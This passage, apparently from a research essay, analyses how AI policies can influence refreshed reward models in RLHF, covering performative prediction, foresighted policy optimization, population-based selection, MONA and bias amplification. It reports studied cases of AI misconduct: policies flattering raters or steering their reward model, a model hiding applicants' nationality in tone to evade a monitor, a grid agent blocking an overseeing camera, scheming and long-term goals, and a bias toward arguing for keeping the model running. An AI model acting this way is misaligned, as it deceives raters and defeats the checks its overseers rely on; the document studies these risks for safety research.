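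In both versions of the example, the full gradient is the slope of the rater's label. When the labels are sound, this is also the slope of true utility, so foresight corrects the reward model's error about detail. But if the policy can sway the labels, foresight rewards manipulation that myopic training would not. Gauthier and colleagues mostly present the steering term as a correction. In their discussion of related work, however, they describe sycophancy (tailoring answers to please) as an optimal strategy for a policy that can steer its reward model into overestimating its outputs.

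Flattery can still do harm under myopic training. Suppose a policy learned from its original demonstrations to flatter by $f=5$. Fitting the extra approval raises $w$, the only parameter available, so the reward model overrates detail even more than before. Ordinary training now stops at $t=5$, where utility is −5. This result is worse than the one without flattery, even though nothing in the process rewards the policy for flattering.

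The example also depends on the reward model having no input for $f$. If it had one, it could learn from the labels to reward flattery. Ordinary training in the next round would then increase flattery because it raises the current score, even without an incentive that spans rounds.

### Stable points and optimal points

Outside language models, the same gap between retraining and foresight arises whenever a prediction affects what it predicts. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020), in *Performative Prediction*, give the example of a bank that charges a high interest rate because it predicts that a customer may default, which makes default more likely. They write $\mathcal{D}(\theta)$ for the data that results from using a model with parameters $\theta$, and they distinguish two kinds of solution:

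$$\theta_{\text{PO}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta)}\,\ell(Z;\theta),\qquad \theta_{\text{PS}}=\arg\min_\theta\;\mathbb{E}_{Z\sim\mathcal{D}(\theta_{\text{PS}})}\,\ell(Z;\theta)$$

A performatively optimal model, $\theta_{\text{PO}}$, has the lowest loss when each model is evaluated on the data it would itself produce. A performatively stable model, $\theta_{\text{PS}}$, has the lowest loss of any model on the data that $\theta_{\text{PS}}$ produces, so retraining on that data returns the same model. If repeated retraining converges, it converges to a stable model, which may not be optimal.

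In the worked example, $t=4$ is stable because $w=0$ there, so every output scores zero and the policy can't improve its score by changing. The optimum, $t=2$, isn't stable because $w$ is still 2 there and extra detail would raise the score.

The optimal solution can be less well calibrated than the stable one, as another example from Perdomo and colleagues shows. A model predicts a coin flip, and its prediction affects the coin. With one choice of numbers, the model predicts a probability of heads of $0.5+\theta$, and the true probability is $0.7+0.2\theta$. Retraining from $\theta=0$ gives 0.2, then 0.24, then 0.248, and approaches the stable value of 0.25, where the model predicts 75% and heads comes up 75% of the time. The optimal value of $\theta$ is one third. There the model predicts 83% and heads comes up only 77% of the time, yet the average squared error is 0.183, compared with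 0.188 at the stable point. The exaggerated prediction biases the coin further toward heads, which makes it easier to predict. The news recommender that drives away readers with unpredictable clicks benefits in the same way.

Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges to a stable point if the loss is smooth and strongly convex and a small change in the model changes the data only slightly. A strongly convex loss curves upwards by at least some fixed amount in every direction. If any of these conditions fails, retraining may never converge. Under similar conditions, stable and optimal points lie close together. But in *Outside the Echo Chamber*, Miller, Perdomo and Zrnic (2021) stress that stable points can be far from optimal in general, and they develop methods that aim for the optimum directly.

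Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic (2022), in *Performative Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that change their own rewards and environment, and show that repeated optimisation reaches a stable policy under certain assumptions. *Local and Global Stability in Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) drops the assumption that the environment responds only mildly, and finds that a mixture of successive policies can still reach a local form of stability. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) argues that earlier methods reach stable but suboptimal policies, and aims for the optimal one.

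That change of aim matters a great deal when the reward model is refreshed, because a method for finding the optimum has to credit the policy for its effect on the data, which makes the fourth premise true by design.

Several papers had already combined reward learning and policy training in a two-level problem where the upper level accounts for how the lower one responds. According to the survey *AI Alignment through a Game-theoretic Lens* (2026), STA-RLHF, a 2024 method, makes the policy the leader, or upper level. Gauthier and colleagues use the same order and add the explicit formula for the steering term. *PARL* (Chakraborty, Bedi and colleagues, 2023) puts the reward model in the upper level. Its extra term measures how the trained policy would respond to a different reward model and is used to update the reward model, so it gives the policy no credit for steering. *SAIL* (Ding, Chakraborty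 and colleagues, 2024) begins with the same order as PARL but expresses the reward through the policy's own probabilities, leaving a single set of parameters to train. Half of its gradient matches direct preference optimisation, a method that trains a policy on comparisons without a separate reward model. The other half credits the policy for its effect on which comparisons arise. *Stackelberg Learning from Human Feedback* (Pásztor, Kleine Buening and Krause, 2026) also uses a leader and a follower, but both are policies.

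SAIL therefore contains a gradient term that responds to the policy's influence on its own training data. The objective measures how well the reward implied by the policy predicts the raters' choices, so this term makes the policy more likely to produce comparisons whose labels are easy to predict. This resembles the incentive to make the coin more lopsided. Ding and colleagues present the term as a fix for the mismatch between old data and new outputs, and report better results than earlier iterative methods. *On the Convergence of Self-Improving Online LLM Alignment* (2026) notes that the original method has no formal guarantee of convergence.

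### Alignment collapse and foresighted policy optimization

Gauthier and colleagues give two accounts of how leaving out the steering term leads to alignment collapse. In the first, from the main text, retraining reinforces the errors that the policy exploits. In the second, from an appendix, retraining may correct an error, but by then the policy has shifted to outputs that the reward model still overrates. The worked example follows the second account, since each refit corrects the score for the current reply but leaves the next reply's score wrong.

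They also prove a case in which retraining can't help, using a reward model that scores an output $y$ as $w\cdot y$, where both are lists of numbers. A policy that maximises this score, minus a penalty for large outputs, produces an output that points in the same direction as $w$. The reward model then trains only on that output, so retraining can lengthen or shorten $w$ but can't turn it. The random starting direction of $w$ therefore persists through every round. Under some conditions on the learning rate and other settings, the policy's output settles beyond the best point in that direction.

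Their remedy, foresighted policy optimization (FPO), adds the steering term back to the policy's objective with an adjustable weight. This deliberately gives training the forward-looking credit that the fourth premise describes. The exact version requires inverting the Hessian, which is impractical for a large reward model, so they propose two approximations.

The relaxed version assumes that the Hessian is the identity matrix, uses the current reward model instead of the fully refitted one, and considers only how training on an output would change that same output's score. For outputs with numerical labels, the correction becomes

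$$-\big(r_\phi(x,y)-U(x,y)\big)\,\big\|\nabla_\phi r_\phi(x,y)\big\|^2$$

where $U$ is true utility. It penalises outputs that the reward model overrates and favours those it underrates, most strongly where the score is sensitive to the reward model's parameters. The difficulty is that it requires $U$. Developers who could compute true utility for every output would have little need for a reward model.

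The lookahead version avoids this by comparing two successive versions of the reward model:

$$r_{\phi_t}(x,y)-r_{\phi_{t-1}}(x,y)$$

If the reward model's latest update lowered an output's score, the previous version probably overrated that output, so the method penalizes the policy for producing it. This reasoning is exact only to first order, and only if the update trained on that same output. In practice, the reward model also trains on other outputs, and the method assumes that the combined update still moves scores in the right direction.

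These approximations would also affect flattery differently. If developers used rater labels in place of $U$, the relaxed correction would rise with $f$ and reward flattery, as the exact steering term does. The lookahead correction wouldn't reward flattery, at least in the worked example, because neither version of the reward model has an input for it. But if the reward model had such an input and had just learned to reward flattery, the lookahead correction would add to that reward.

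### Testing the correction

Gauthier and colleagues first tested FPO in simulations where they knew the true utility. In one, each output was a list of ten numbers, and utility had a single sharp peak of 10. The reward model was a neural network with two hidden layers of 32 units. Over 4,000 iterations, the policy took 15 gradient steps at a time, and the reward model then trained on the 50 most recent outputs. With ordinary training, the policy moved towards the peak at first and then drifted away. With relaxed FPO, it came close to the peak, and the result held across five random seeds.

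The correction in this simulation used true utility directly, so FPO had information about each output that the ordinary policy gradient lacked. The comparison shows that the correction works when its inputs are right, but it doesn't separate the benefit of foresight from that of access to true utility.

In a further experiment, ordinary training used a larger reward model, with 256 units in each hidden layer, and most of the collapse disappeared. With the small reward model, ordinary training also approached the peak when it kept every past output, although increasing the number of stored outputs from 1 to 500 didn't consistently help. So myopic training causes collapse only if the reward model is also wrong about outputs near those the policy currently produces, as the one-parameter model of detail was.

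The derivation assumes that the reward model's loss is strongly convex, which guarantees a single best fit that moves smoothly as the data changes. In the same simulation, Gauthier and colleagues checked the loss at 81 points during training, and the assumption failed at every one. The steering direction from the inverse Hessian still agreed closely with the one from the relaxed influence formula, with an average cosine similarity of 0.956, where 1 means identical directions. But both are approximations, and without strong convexity, the inverse-Hessian formula may not describe how a retrained reward model would change. A direct test would alter the policy slightly, retrain the reward model and measure the difference.

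They then tried FPO on a language model with about a billion parameters, Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct. For each of 500 prompts, the policy wrote eight short answers. Ordinary training selected the answer with the highest score, while FPO selected the one with the highest sum of score and correction. The policy then trained to imitate the selected answer. A frozen copy of the same Llama model stood in for the raters. The researchers call this copy the oracle because its preferences count as the truth in this experiment.

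Afterwards, another language model, Qwen3.5-9B, compared the trained policies' answers to the 817 questions in TruthfulQA, a benchmark about common misconceptions. Its input didn't identify which policy had produced each answer.

| Comparison | Wins | Losses | Ties | Share of wins, ties excluded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Relaxed FPO against ordinary training | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2% |
| Lookahead FPO against ordinary training | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6% |
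| Relaxed FPO against lookahead FPO | 446 | 232 | 139 | 65.8% |

Relaxed FPO consulted the oracle when selecting answers, and ordinary training didn't, so the 63.2% has the same weakness as the simulation. Lookahead FPO had no such advantage, so its 54.6% is a fairer measure of a method developers could use, but the evidence for that result is weak. The reported p-value of 0.029 comes from a one-sided test, and a two-sided test would give 0.057. Nearly half the comparisons were ties. All the training runs used the same random seed, so the p-value reflects variation between questions but not between training runs.

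The lookahead estimate was more reliable. In 92.7% of cases, it matched the oracle on whether the reward model was overconfident or underconfident. The correction changed which answer the policy trained on in 224 of the 500 iterations.

It is less clear what the oracle's preferences represented. It rated an answer by the probability the frozen Llama model assigned to its wording, which doesn't measure whether the answer is true. Relaxed FPO may therefore have worked partly by keeping the policy close to its original behaviour, as a stronger KL penalty might. The judge was also instructed to punish confident false statements, which could favour a policy that declines to answer. In one published example, the policy from ordinary training correctly answered that no common vaccine permanently modifies DNA, while the policy from relaxed FPO said it couldn't provide information.

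The reward model was also unusually easy to analyse. The researchers trained only its final layer, the head, and froze the rest, so the score is a weighted sum of fixed features and the loss on comparisons is convex. Such a model fits the theory much better than one whose features also change at each refresh. In this setup, a policy can shift the weights on existing features but can't influence which features the reward model learns. The researchers ran the experiment on a laptop and describe it as a proof of concept.

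In these tests, the policy can't change the standard behind the labels, because the simulated utility is a fixed formula and the Llama oracle is frozen, so earlier outputs don't affect its judgement. The experiments therefore test foresight only where the flattery problem can't develop over successive rounds.

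## How selection, long horizons and a model's own goals can supply the incentive

Gauthier and colleagues propose foresighted policy optimization, which deliberately restores the steering term that ordinary policy updates leave out. Developers can also make the fourth premise true unintentionally, by choosing between versions of a policy using scores collected after the reward model is refreshed, or by training an agent on tasks so long that a refresh happens partway through. A model may also develop a goal that concerns later reward, or something that depends on it, even though no update favoured this.

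### Selection on top of myopic updates

Krueger and colleagues used population-based training to study selection. This method trains many learners in parallel. At regular intervals, it compares their scores, replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, and slightly varies settings such as the learning rate. The ordinary updates between comparisons are the inner loop, and the copying is the outer loop.

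In their first test, a learner repeatedly predicts two random numbers, each with an average of zero. Its loss is the squared error, so predicting zero for both minimizes the expected loss on any one step. But if it predicts more than 0.5 for one of the numbers, the other number will be exactly zero on the next step. A prediction just above 0.5 adds about 0.25 to the current expected loss and removes the other number's variance from the next step's expected loss. Each ordinary update uses only the current loss, so it pushes the prediction back towards zero.

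In the second test, a policy plays a game against its past self. At each step it cooperates or defects, and its reward depends on both that choice and the one it made on the previous step.

| Previous step | Reward for defecting now | Reward for cooperating now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 0.5 | 0 |

Defecting always earns the policy half a point now and loses it a full point on the next step. A policy that always cooperates averages 0, and one that always defects averages −0.5. The inner loop was REINFORCE with no weight on later rewards, so it should teach the policy to defect. A learner fails the test if it mostly cooperates.

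Learners almost never failed either test without the outer loop but often failed with it, although the reward and the inner loop were the same. Failures were more common in large populations (up to 1,000 learners) and when comparisons were frequent. A large population is more likely to contain an unusually cooperative learner, and frequent comparisons give the outer loop more chances to copy it.

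Learners failed even when the outer loop compared them after every step using only that step's reward, which made its horizon no longer than the inner loop's. Krueger and colleagues think this happened because a learner's present policy was correlated with its past policy. A learner that cooperates now probably cooperated on the previous step too, so its current reward includes the benefit of that earlier cooperation. A lone defector among cooperators earns 0.5 at first, but on the next step its earlier defection lowers its reward to −0.5, below the cooperators' 0.

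In a test of this, an outer loop that adjusted the parameters to maximise total reward over the interval produced cooperation only when the interval was longer than one step. Looking further ahead can therefore reveal the incentive, but so can comparing learners that are each affected by their own past behaviour. So in a refresh loop, developers can favour steering without adding up scores over several rounds. One score after a refresh is enough if each version's own outputs shaped the reward model that scores it.

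The same correlation can occur without an outer loop. Q-learning, another standard algorithm, keeps an average reward for each action and usually picks the action with the higher average. In this experiment, it chose at random 10% of the time. Because it mostly repeated its previous action, the average for each action came mainly from steps that followed the same action. It ended up cooperating most of the time in 10 of 30 runs. But this required a special starting point, including an invented memory of a bad result from defecting. Without such a start, Q-learning always learned to defect.

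Krueger and colleagues also simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. Putting an article at the top of the page made the type of user who saw it more interested in similar articles, and users who liked what they saw came back more often. The recommender learned to predict clicks. Every ten steps, the outer loop compared 20 recommenders on accuracy and replaced the worst with copies of the best, without varying their settings. This is close to how developers choose between saved versions of a model.

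Selection made the recommenders accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and the mix of users change faster. The simulation is designed so that recommendations change users, so some change would have happened without selection, and only the difference between runs with and without it is evidence of a revealed incentive. Selection was associated with less change in users among recommenders with accuracy below 60%, and with more change only above that level. The results also depended on starting with a roughly even mix of users and on the mix changing faster than users' interests.

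### Where context swapping worked

Context swapping moves each learner to another copy of the environment at every step, which separates the learner from the results of its own past behaviour. If there are more environment copies than steps between the outer loop's comparisons, no learner returns to a copy before the next comparison. Cooperating then raises a competitor's score and lowers the learner's own chance of being copied.

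In both tests, context swapping brought failures down to nearly the level without an outer loop. The main exception was a population of ten learners compared after every step, which still cooperated up to 20% of the time. Context swapping also stopped Q-learning from settling into cooperation. But in the recommender simulation, it had no significant effect on how much users changed under selection, and without selection it mainly made learning harder. Krueger and colleagues explain that the copies drift apart as their users change, so a recommender that suits one copy may do badly in the next.

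A comparable safeguard for RLHF would be to train several policies and swap their reward models after each refresh, so that no policy is trained against a reward model fitted to its own outputs. But this could fail for the same reason. If one policy writes long answers and another writes short ones, a reward model fitted to the short answers would be unreliable on the long ones, which is the problem refreshing is meant to solve.

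### Choosing a checkpoint after a refresh

Suppose developers have two versions of a policy, A and B, and measure each by how far its average score exceeds that of a fixed set of reference answers, because raw scores from two reward models may have different zero points. Version A leads the reference answers by 1.0 both before and after the refresh. Version B leads by 0.9 before and 1.3 after. The developers would keep A if they chose before the refresh and B if they chose afterwards, even though the policy updates are identical in both cases.

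The old reward model may have underrated B's answers, and correct labels may have fixed the mistake. B's improvement therefore doesn't prove that it steered the reward model in a harmful way. Selecting on the later score favours improvement from either cause.

The effect of selection also depends on whether A and B share a reward model. Suppose B's clumsy answers without citations cause the next reward model to score citations higher. If that reward model also scores A, A's cited answers gain too, and B may have no advantage. If each version has its own reward model, only B benefits. Selection therefore favours steering only to the extent that it helps one version more than its competitors.

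Within a round, selection can't favor a model for its effect on the next reward model if the selection happens before that reward model is trained. *Alignment Tampering* (2026) describes a pipeline with this order in an experiment on whether repeated refreshes reduce a bias in the policy. The researchers pick the best-performing model and sample four answers from it for each of 2,560 new prompts. A language model, GPT-4.1, ranks the answers, and the researchers retrain the reward model on the old and new data together. They then train the policy again from the initial model.

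Selection also passes on very little information. Choosing one of $n$ versions conveys at most $\log_2 n$ bits, which is 3 bits for eight versions and just under 10 for a thousand. A team that chose among eight versions every month would add at most 36 bits in a year. That is far too little to build an elaborate steering strategy into a model with billions of parameters. But if only some versions already steer by chance, one bit is enough to pick one of them.

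A rough calculation shows how strongly picking the top-scoring version once might favour steering. Suppose that 10% of the variance in scores after the refresh comes from how well the versions steer, the rest is unrelated to steering, and both parts are normally distributed. On average, the best of eight versions then scores 1.42 standard deviations above the mean, and its steering ability is about 0.45 standard deviations above the mean. A few such choices in a row could add up if later versions inherit the ability to steer and chance keeps producing new differences in it.

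Choices about settings are harder to see than choices between checkpoints. *Scheming AIs* mentions "grad student descent", a joking name for researchers trying different algorithms and keeping the ones that work best, but treats it as too weak to matter much next to ordinary updates. *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), a survey, describes developers who repeatedly retrain reward models, rewrite written principles and strengthen AI judges before training the policy again. At each revision, they can keep whatever did well under the previous one. The survey's main concern, though, is policies adapting to each improved evaluator, which they can do without having influenced it beforehand.

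Krueger and colleagues experimented on tiny learners without a reward model, and their outer loops acted far more often than developers choose between language models. A direct test would put several versions of a language model through the same number of refreshes. It would select some versions by their scores before the last refresh and others by their scores after it, then compare how much each group had changed its reward model.

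### Returns that cross a refresh

In the simplest form of RLHF, the policy writes one answer, gets one score and starts afresh, so no reward from after a refresh counts towards it. An agent that works on a project for weeks is different if developers train it on the total reward for the project. Write $k(j)$ for the round whose reward model is in use at step $j$. The return that the agent earns from step $i$ onwards is then

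$$G_i=\sum_{j\ge i}\gamma^{\,j-i}\,r_{k(j)}(x_j,y_j)$$

where the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, gives distant rewards less weight. If a refresh falls between steps $i$ and $j$, the score at step $j$ comes from the new reward model. If the output at step $i$ also went to raters, the agent gets credit for the way that output changed its later scores. The incentivized episode then includes the refresh, and the fourth premise holds without any outer loop.

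The trick with the clumsy health answers earned 5 points and then 8, while honest effort earned 6 in each round. If the second round is weighted by $\gamma$, the trick has the higher return when $5+8\gamma>6+6\gamma$, or when $\gamma$ is above one half. Developers usually discount at each step. With a factor of 0.999, the weight falls to one half after about 693 steps, so the trick would have the higher return only if the gain came sooner than that. Without a discount, the later gain keeps its full weight however long the project lasts.

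Memory that persists across a reward model refresh makes such a strategy easier to carry out. An agent could note that it has been giving raters clumsy answers, then stop once its notes show that the reward model has changed. Without memory, the policy has to infer from the prompt which stage it is in. But memory doesn't create the incentive by itself, because some update still has to connect the earlier behaviour to the later score.

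Longer horizons make this incentive harder to avoid. Carroll and colleagues show that, under weak conditions, maximising the ratings a person gives at each moment over a long enough period always creates an incentive to influence how the person rates. If a refreshed reward model takes the place of the changing person, a return that spans many refreshes should create the same kind of incentive, provided the agent's outputs can change the reward model enough.

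Recent evidence suggests that language models can learn to give up early reward when training covers several attempts. *Scaling In-Context Online Learning Capability of LLMs via Cross-Episode Meta-RL* (2026) trained Qwen3 models of 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to improve over successive attempts at a task, with the earlier attempts kept in context. On maze and code-breaking games that the models hadn't trained on, larger models improved most on the third attempt and only slightly on the first, where the largest sometimes did worse. This is consistent with using the first attempt to gather information. But the researchers reported the checkpoints that did best on the third attempt, which itself favours models that sacrifice the first. The models were also learning about a fixed task and had no reward model to influence.

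### Shortening the horizon with MONA

A return that stops before the next refresh would remove this incentive, but an agent rewarded only for its next step may fail to plan. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a way to keep some of the planning. The name stands for myopic optimization with non-myopic approval. The agent trains on one step at a time, but the reward for that step includes an overseer's estimate of how useful it will be later:

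$$\pi(s_i)=\arg\max_\pi\;\Big[r^I\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big)+r^A\big(s_i,\pi(s_i)\big)\Big]$$

Here $s_i$ is the situation at step $i$, $r^I$ is the immediate reward and $r^A$ is the overseer's approval. The overseer judges each step without seeing how it turns out. If an agent writes a project plan, for example, the overseer rewards the plan for looking sensible, and the project's eventual success doesn't add to that reward. Farquhar and colleagues prove that at each step the agent has a control incentive over its current situation and rewards but not over later ones, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning gives it a control incentive over all of them.

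They tested this in three settings. In the first, Gemini 1.5 Flash wrote test cases for a programming problem and then code that had to pass them. The reward for the test cases depended on whether they were correct, not on whether they covered the whole problem. Ordinary training taught the model to write correct but very simple tests, which poor code could pass. With MONA, the model got a lower reward during training but did better on separate, high-quality tests.

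The second setting used loan applications. The model had to rewrite each application without the applicant's nationality and then decide from the rewritten text alone. A monitor penalised any mention of nationality, but the researchers had built the data so that nationality always predicted the right answer. After ordinary training, the model encoded nationality in the tone of its rewrites. In one case, it described the same finances favourably for a Welsh applicant and doubtfully for an English one. After training with MONA, it scored about as well as it could without using nationality, and changing the nationality in an application hardly affected its performance.

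The third was a simple grid game in which an agent had to push one box into a hole. A camera ended the game when it detected a box going in. An agent with a long horizon learned to block the camera with one box so that it could score with both, while a fully myopic agent didn't. A longer horizon also made the agent better at the task when the overseer's approval was unreliable, so developers may have to choose between better performance and less risk. They can set this trade-off by limiting the return to a fixed number of steps. In a refresh loop, the cut-off would need to come before the first score from the next reward model.

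None of MONA's experiments retrained a reward model. The programming experiment comes closest, because the model wrote some of the tests used to judge its later work, but the reward model didn't learn from those tests. MONA's logic extends to retraining the reward model, but the experiments support it only for shorter chains of two steps or a simple game.

How developers construct the approval also matters. When Farquhar and colleagues let a frozen model finish the loan task and used the result as approval, the agent again learned to hide nationality in its text. Rescoring old outputs with the next reward model would undo MONA in the same way. An overseer's prediction could also bring the incentive back. If she approved of an output because she expected the next reward model to score it highly, the policy would learn to produce such outputs before the refresh happened.

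MONA also doesn't remove tricks that earn reward in a single step, such as flattering a rater for immediate approval. And it prevents an agent from learning effective strategies that the overseer doesn't understand, which is why Farquhar and colleagues didn't recommend it for the systems of early 2025. They add that it changes only what reinforcement learning encourages. A model that acquired a lasting character another way might still pursue a plan that its updates never rewarded.

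### Goals that reach beyond the episode

*Scheming AIs* gives several reasons why a model might develop a goal that extends past the incentivized episode. A goal may have no time limit unless training supplies one. A model that gets five minutes to solve a maths problem may learn the goal of solving it, and may keep that goal after the five minutes are up. A model may also measure time in words or steps instead of days, so a limit learned in training may not match the end of an episode. Training updates could also extend a goal's time horizon if that raised reward. A model with a long-term goal might seek high scores to prevent training from changing that goal, and those scores would reinforce it.

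There are good objections to each. If the model spent its five minutes writing a public letter asking others to solve the problem, it would get a low score and training would discourage this. Before a model understands that it is in training, developers can also offer it a choice between reward now and more reward later, and penalise it for waiting. Once it understands this, it may take the immediate reward just to avoid the penalty. Training may also fail to lengthen a goal's time horizon, because it changes a model in small steps and a slightly longer horizon may bring no extra reward. Carlsmith doubts that a tiny change to the brain of someone who mostly wants to spend time with his family would make him care about the distant future. But Carlsmith doesn't rule this route out, because intuitions about what many small changes can produce are often wrong.

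The first objection is weaker for refreshes than for most long-term plans, because a policy may be able to steer the next reward model without losing reward in the current round. In the worked example, the ordinary gradient on flattery was zero, so training wouldn't teach a policy to flatter raters, or discourage one that already flattered them to raise its later scores.

A long-term goal doesn't always lead to steering. *Scheming AIs* distinguishes a model whose goal is to score well by the standards of 2023 from one whose goal is to score well by whatever standards its developers use later. The first has little reason to influence the next reward model, because the 2023 standards can't change. The second might try to predict or manipulate the new standards. Carlsmith thinks the first kind is less likely, since a model that still followed the 2023 standards in 2024 would lose reward wherever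 the two years' standards differed. Refreshing the reward model may therefore remove the goal that gives a model less reason to steer. However, a model can also keep up with new standards by pursuing each round's reward as it comes, without caring about later rounds.

How a model would steer its reward model also depends on its goal. A model that wants high scores would prefer a generous reward model, while one that wants to keep some other goal would prefer a reward model that doesn't penalise the behaviour that goal leads to, even if another would give higher scores. To steer, either model would need to know that raters compare its outputs and that developers retrain the reward model on the results. It would also have to behave consistently across many outputs, since one comparison among tens of thousands has almost no effect.

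*Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* focuses on models that want reward. It argues that wanting reward in the current episode and wanting it over all time are so similar that a model could easily drift from one to the other, and that training may select only weakly against wanting it over all time. The argument is about what training could produce and includes no measurement of how often this happens.

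Experimental evidence about goals of this kind is mixed. In work by Greenblatt and colleagues, a language model reasoned about its own retraining. Carlsmith considers this more direct evidence of what models tend to do than tests that prompt a model with a goal, because the model acted mainly on its default motivations. But *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming* points out that models such as DeepSeek-R1-Zero showed no trace of scheming in their written reasoning during ordinary training, even though nothing in that training penalised harmful thoughts. That model dates from early 2025, so its behaviour is weak evidence about more capable models. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) criticises research on scheming for lacking a strong theoretical framework, which makes it harder to tell whether such behaviour comes from a lasting goal.

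A model that wants a high score and a model that wants to do the task well are hard to tell apart, because they behave alike whenever good work gets the high score. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) tries to separate them by training a model on invented documents that change its beliefs about what the grader rewards. If its behaviour follows the new beliefs, it was probably pursuing the grader's approval. None of these studies measured whether a model changed its outputs to influence its next reward model. Researchers could adapt Apollo Research's method to test this by training one copy of a model on documents saying that developers will retrain the reward model on its outputs, and another copy on documents saying that they won't. They could then check whether the two copies produce different outputs while the current reward model stays the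 same.

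## How biased samples become biased rewards without any incentive

A policy can distort its next reward model even if nothing in training responds to later reward. If an unwanted trait tends to appear in the policy's better outputs, raters who pick those outputs for their quality also teach the reward model to reward the trait. This requires only the first three premises, so the problem remains even if developers have ruled out selection across rounds, long returns and long-term goals.

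### What a label leaves out

A comparison records which output won but not why. When two traits always occur together, the labels can't show which one led to the preference, as with the warm replies that also contained more emojis. How the reward model divides credit between the traits then depends on how it is trained. Suppose its score is $uq+vt$, where $q$ is 1 for a good answer and 0 for a poor one, and $t$ is 1 for an answer that mentions a certain brand and 0 otherwise. If every pair compares a good answer that mentions the brand with a poor answer that doesn't, and the labels imply that the good answer should score two points higher, they determine only the sum $u+v=2$.

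If both weights start at zero, each update changes them by the same amount, so training ends with $u=v=1$. A poor answer that names the brand now scores 1 point, the same as a good answer that doesn't, although the raters cared only about quality. Policy training will then make brand names more common. This would happen even if the developers planned to discard the next batch of comparisons, so it doesn't depend on the policy's effect on later reward models.

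Pairs in which both answers name the brand would help, because they differ only in quality. They would push $u$ towards 2, which leaves nothing for $v$ to explain. But a real reward model can detect a word far more easily than quality, so it may still assign part of the reward to the word.

Shapira and colleagues analyse a more general case. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026), they show that only mixed pairs, in which one output has the trait and the other lacks it, can create a gap between the average scores of the two kinds of output. For an ideal reward model with unlimited data, the gap has the same sign as

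$$B=\mathbb{E}\left[\log\frac{P}{1-P}\right]$$

where $P$ is the probability that the output with the trait wins, and the average runs over mixed pairs. Winning most comparisons isn't always enough to make $B$ positive. If the trait wins 60% of the time in nine pairs out of ten but only 1% of the time in the tenth, $B$ is about −0.09, and the reward model scores the trait slightly lower on average.

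### A model whose better answers carried a bias

*Alignment Tampering* tested the mechanism on a version of Qwen2.5-7B whose better answers tended to contain the word "AI", whether or not it was relevant. The researchers say the effect doesn't require the model to know it is in training, although the paper's title suggests a motive.

The model answered each of 5,120 prompts four times. GPT-4.1 ranked the answers by helpfulness and harmlessness, and the best and worst answers to each prompt became a pair. When two answers had similar content, GPT-4.1 chose the one without the word "AI" 79.4% of the time, so it didn't favour the word itself. Twenty crowdworkers also picked the best and worst answers, which gave 993 usable pairs.

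| Which answers contained "AI" | Pairs labelled by GPT-4.1 | Pairs labelled by people |
|---|---|---|
| Only the chosen answer | 41.21% | 36.05% |
| Only the rejected answer | 0.12% | 1.31% |
| Both | 3.12% | 4.23% |
| Neither | 55.55% | 58.41% |

The reward model trained on GPT-4.1's labels learned to favour the word "AI". On 1,000 new pairs with similar content, it scored the version with "AI" higher 76.9% of the time. The average lead was 0.61 points, which corresponds to a 65% chance of being preferred. On a similar test, GPT-4.1 had chosen the version with "AI" only about 21% of the time, so the reward model learned a preference that its rater didn't have.

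Policy training then amplified the bias. The share of answers containing "AI" rose from 19.4% to 100% under both PPO and direct preference optimisation. Best-of-$N$ sampling, which leaves the policy unchanged and returns the highest-scoring of $N$ answers, raised the share from 20% at $N=1$ to 60% at $N=16$. With another version of the model, which used the word in 45% of its answers, the share reached 97%.

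The answers also improved by GPT-4.1's standard, and their win rate against the initial model rose along with the bias. Developers who tracked only the win rate would have thought the training run was successful.

Best-of-$N$ sampling amplified nine other biases, including sexist claims, promotion of Tesla and Coca-Cola, and arguments for keeping the model running. The effect also appeared with Llama-3.1-8B as the base model and with prompts from three other datasets.

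### Where the amplification comes from

The bias toward the word "AI" could spread through the reward model, which had learned to favour it, or through the policy, whose better answers contained it anyway. To tell which, the researchers first replaced their reward model with four public ones that had never trained on this policy's outputs. On pairs with similar content, these scored the version with "AI" higher only 13% to 30% of the time, but best-of-$N$ sampling with them still increased the bias. One of them gave the policy's answers an average of −6.3 if they contained the word and −37.4 if they didn't, because the answers with the word were much better.

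For the reverse test, they trained two ordinary models, Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-3B, against reward models fitted to the biased comparisons. In these models, the word had no link to quality. At the checkpoint with the highest win rate, its share had risen from 10.0% to 21.4% in the Qwen model and from 11.0% to 15.0% in the Llama model. Biased comparisons can therefore pass a bias on to a policy that didn't produce them, which matters for developers who reuse old comparisons for a new model. But the increase was much smaller than in the main experiment, which suggests that most of the amplification there depended on the link between the word and quality in the policy's own outputs. (The models and the choice of checkpoint also differed, so the comparison is rough.)

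The researchers added pairs in which only the chosen answer contained "AI" to an ordinary set of human comparisons. When these pairs made up just 5% of the data, best-of-$N$ sampling amplified the bias about as much as it had with the original biased dataset. This is less surprising if few of the ordinary pairs had "AI" in only one answer, because the added pairs would then supply most of the evidence about the word.

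The strength of the link between the word and answer quality also mattered. When answers with the word were only slightly better than those without it, best-of-16 sampling raised the share of answers containing it from 11.0% to 33.2%. The word appeared only in the chosen answer in 22.56% of pairs, and only in the rejected answer in 0.66%. When answers with and without the word were about equally good, the share didn't rise.

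### How contrast disappears

Refreshing the reward model could correct this kind of error if the new comparisons tested the trait, which requires mixed pairs. Suppose that a share $b$ of the policy's answers to a prompt have the trait. If the developers draw two answers at random, the first has the trait and the second lacks it with probability $b(1-b)$. The opposite order is equally likely, so

$$P(\text{mixed})=2b(1-b)$$

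The share of mixed pairs is 0.32 when $b=0.2$, 0.50 when $b=0.5$ and 0.095 when $b=0.95$. In the last case, a batch of 1,000 comparisons contains about 95 mixed pairs and more than 900 in which both answers have the trait. The labels for those 900 pairs show which of two biased answers is better, but not whether removing the bias would improve either.

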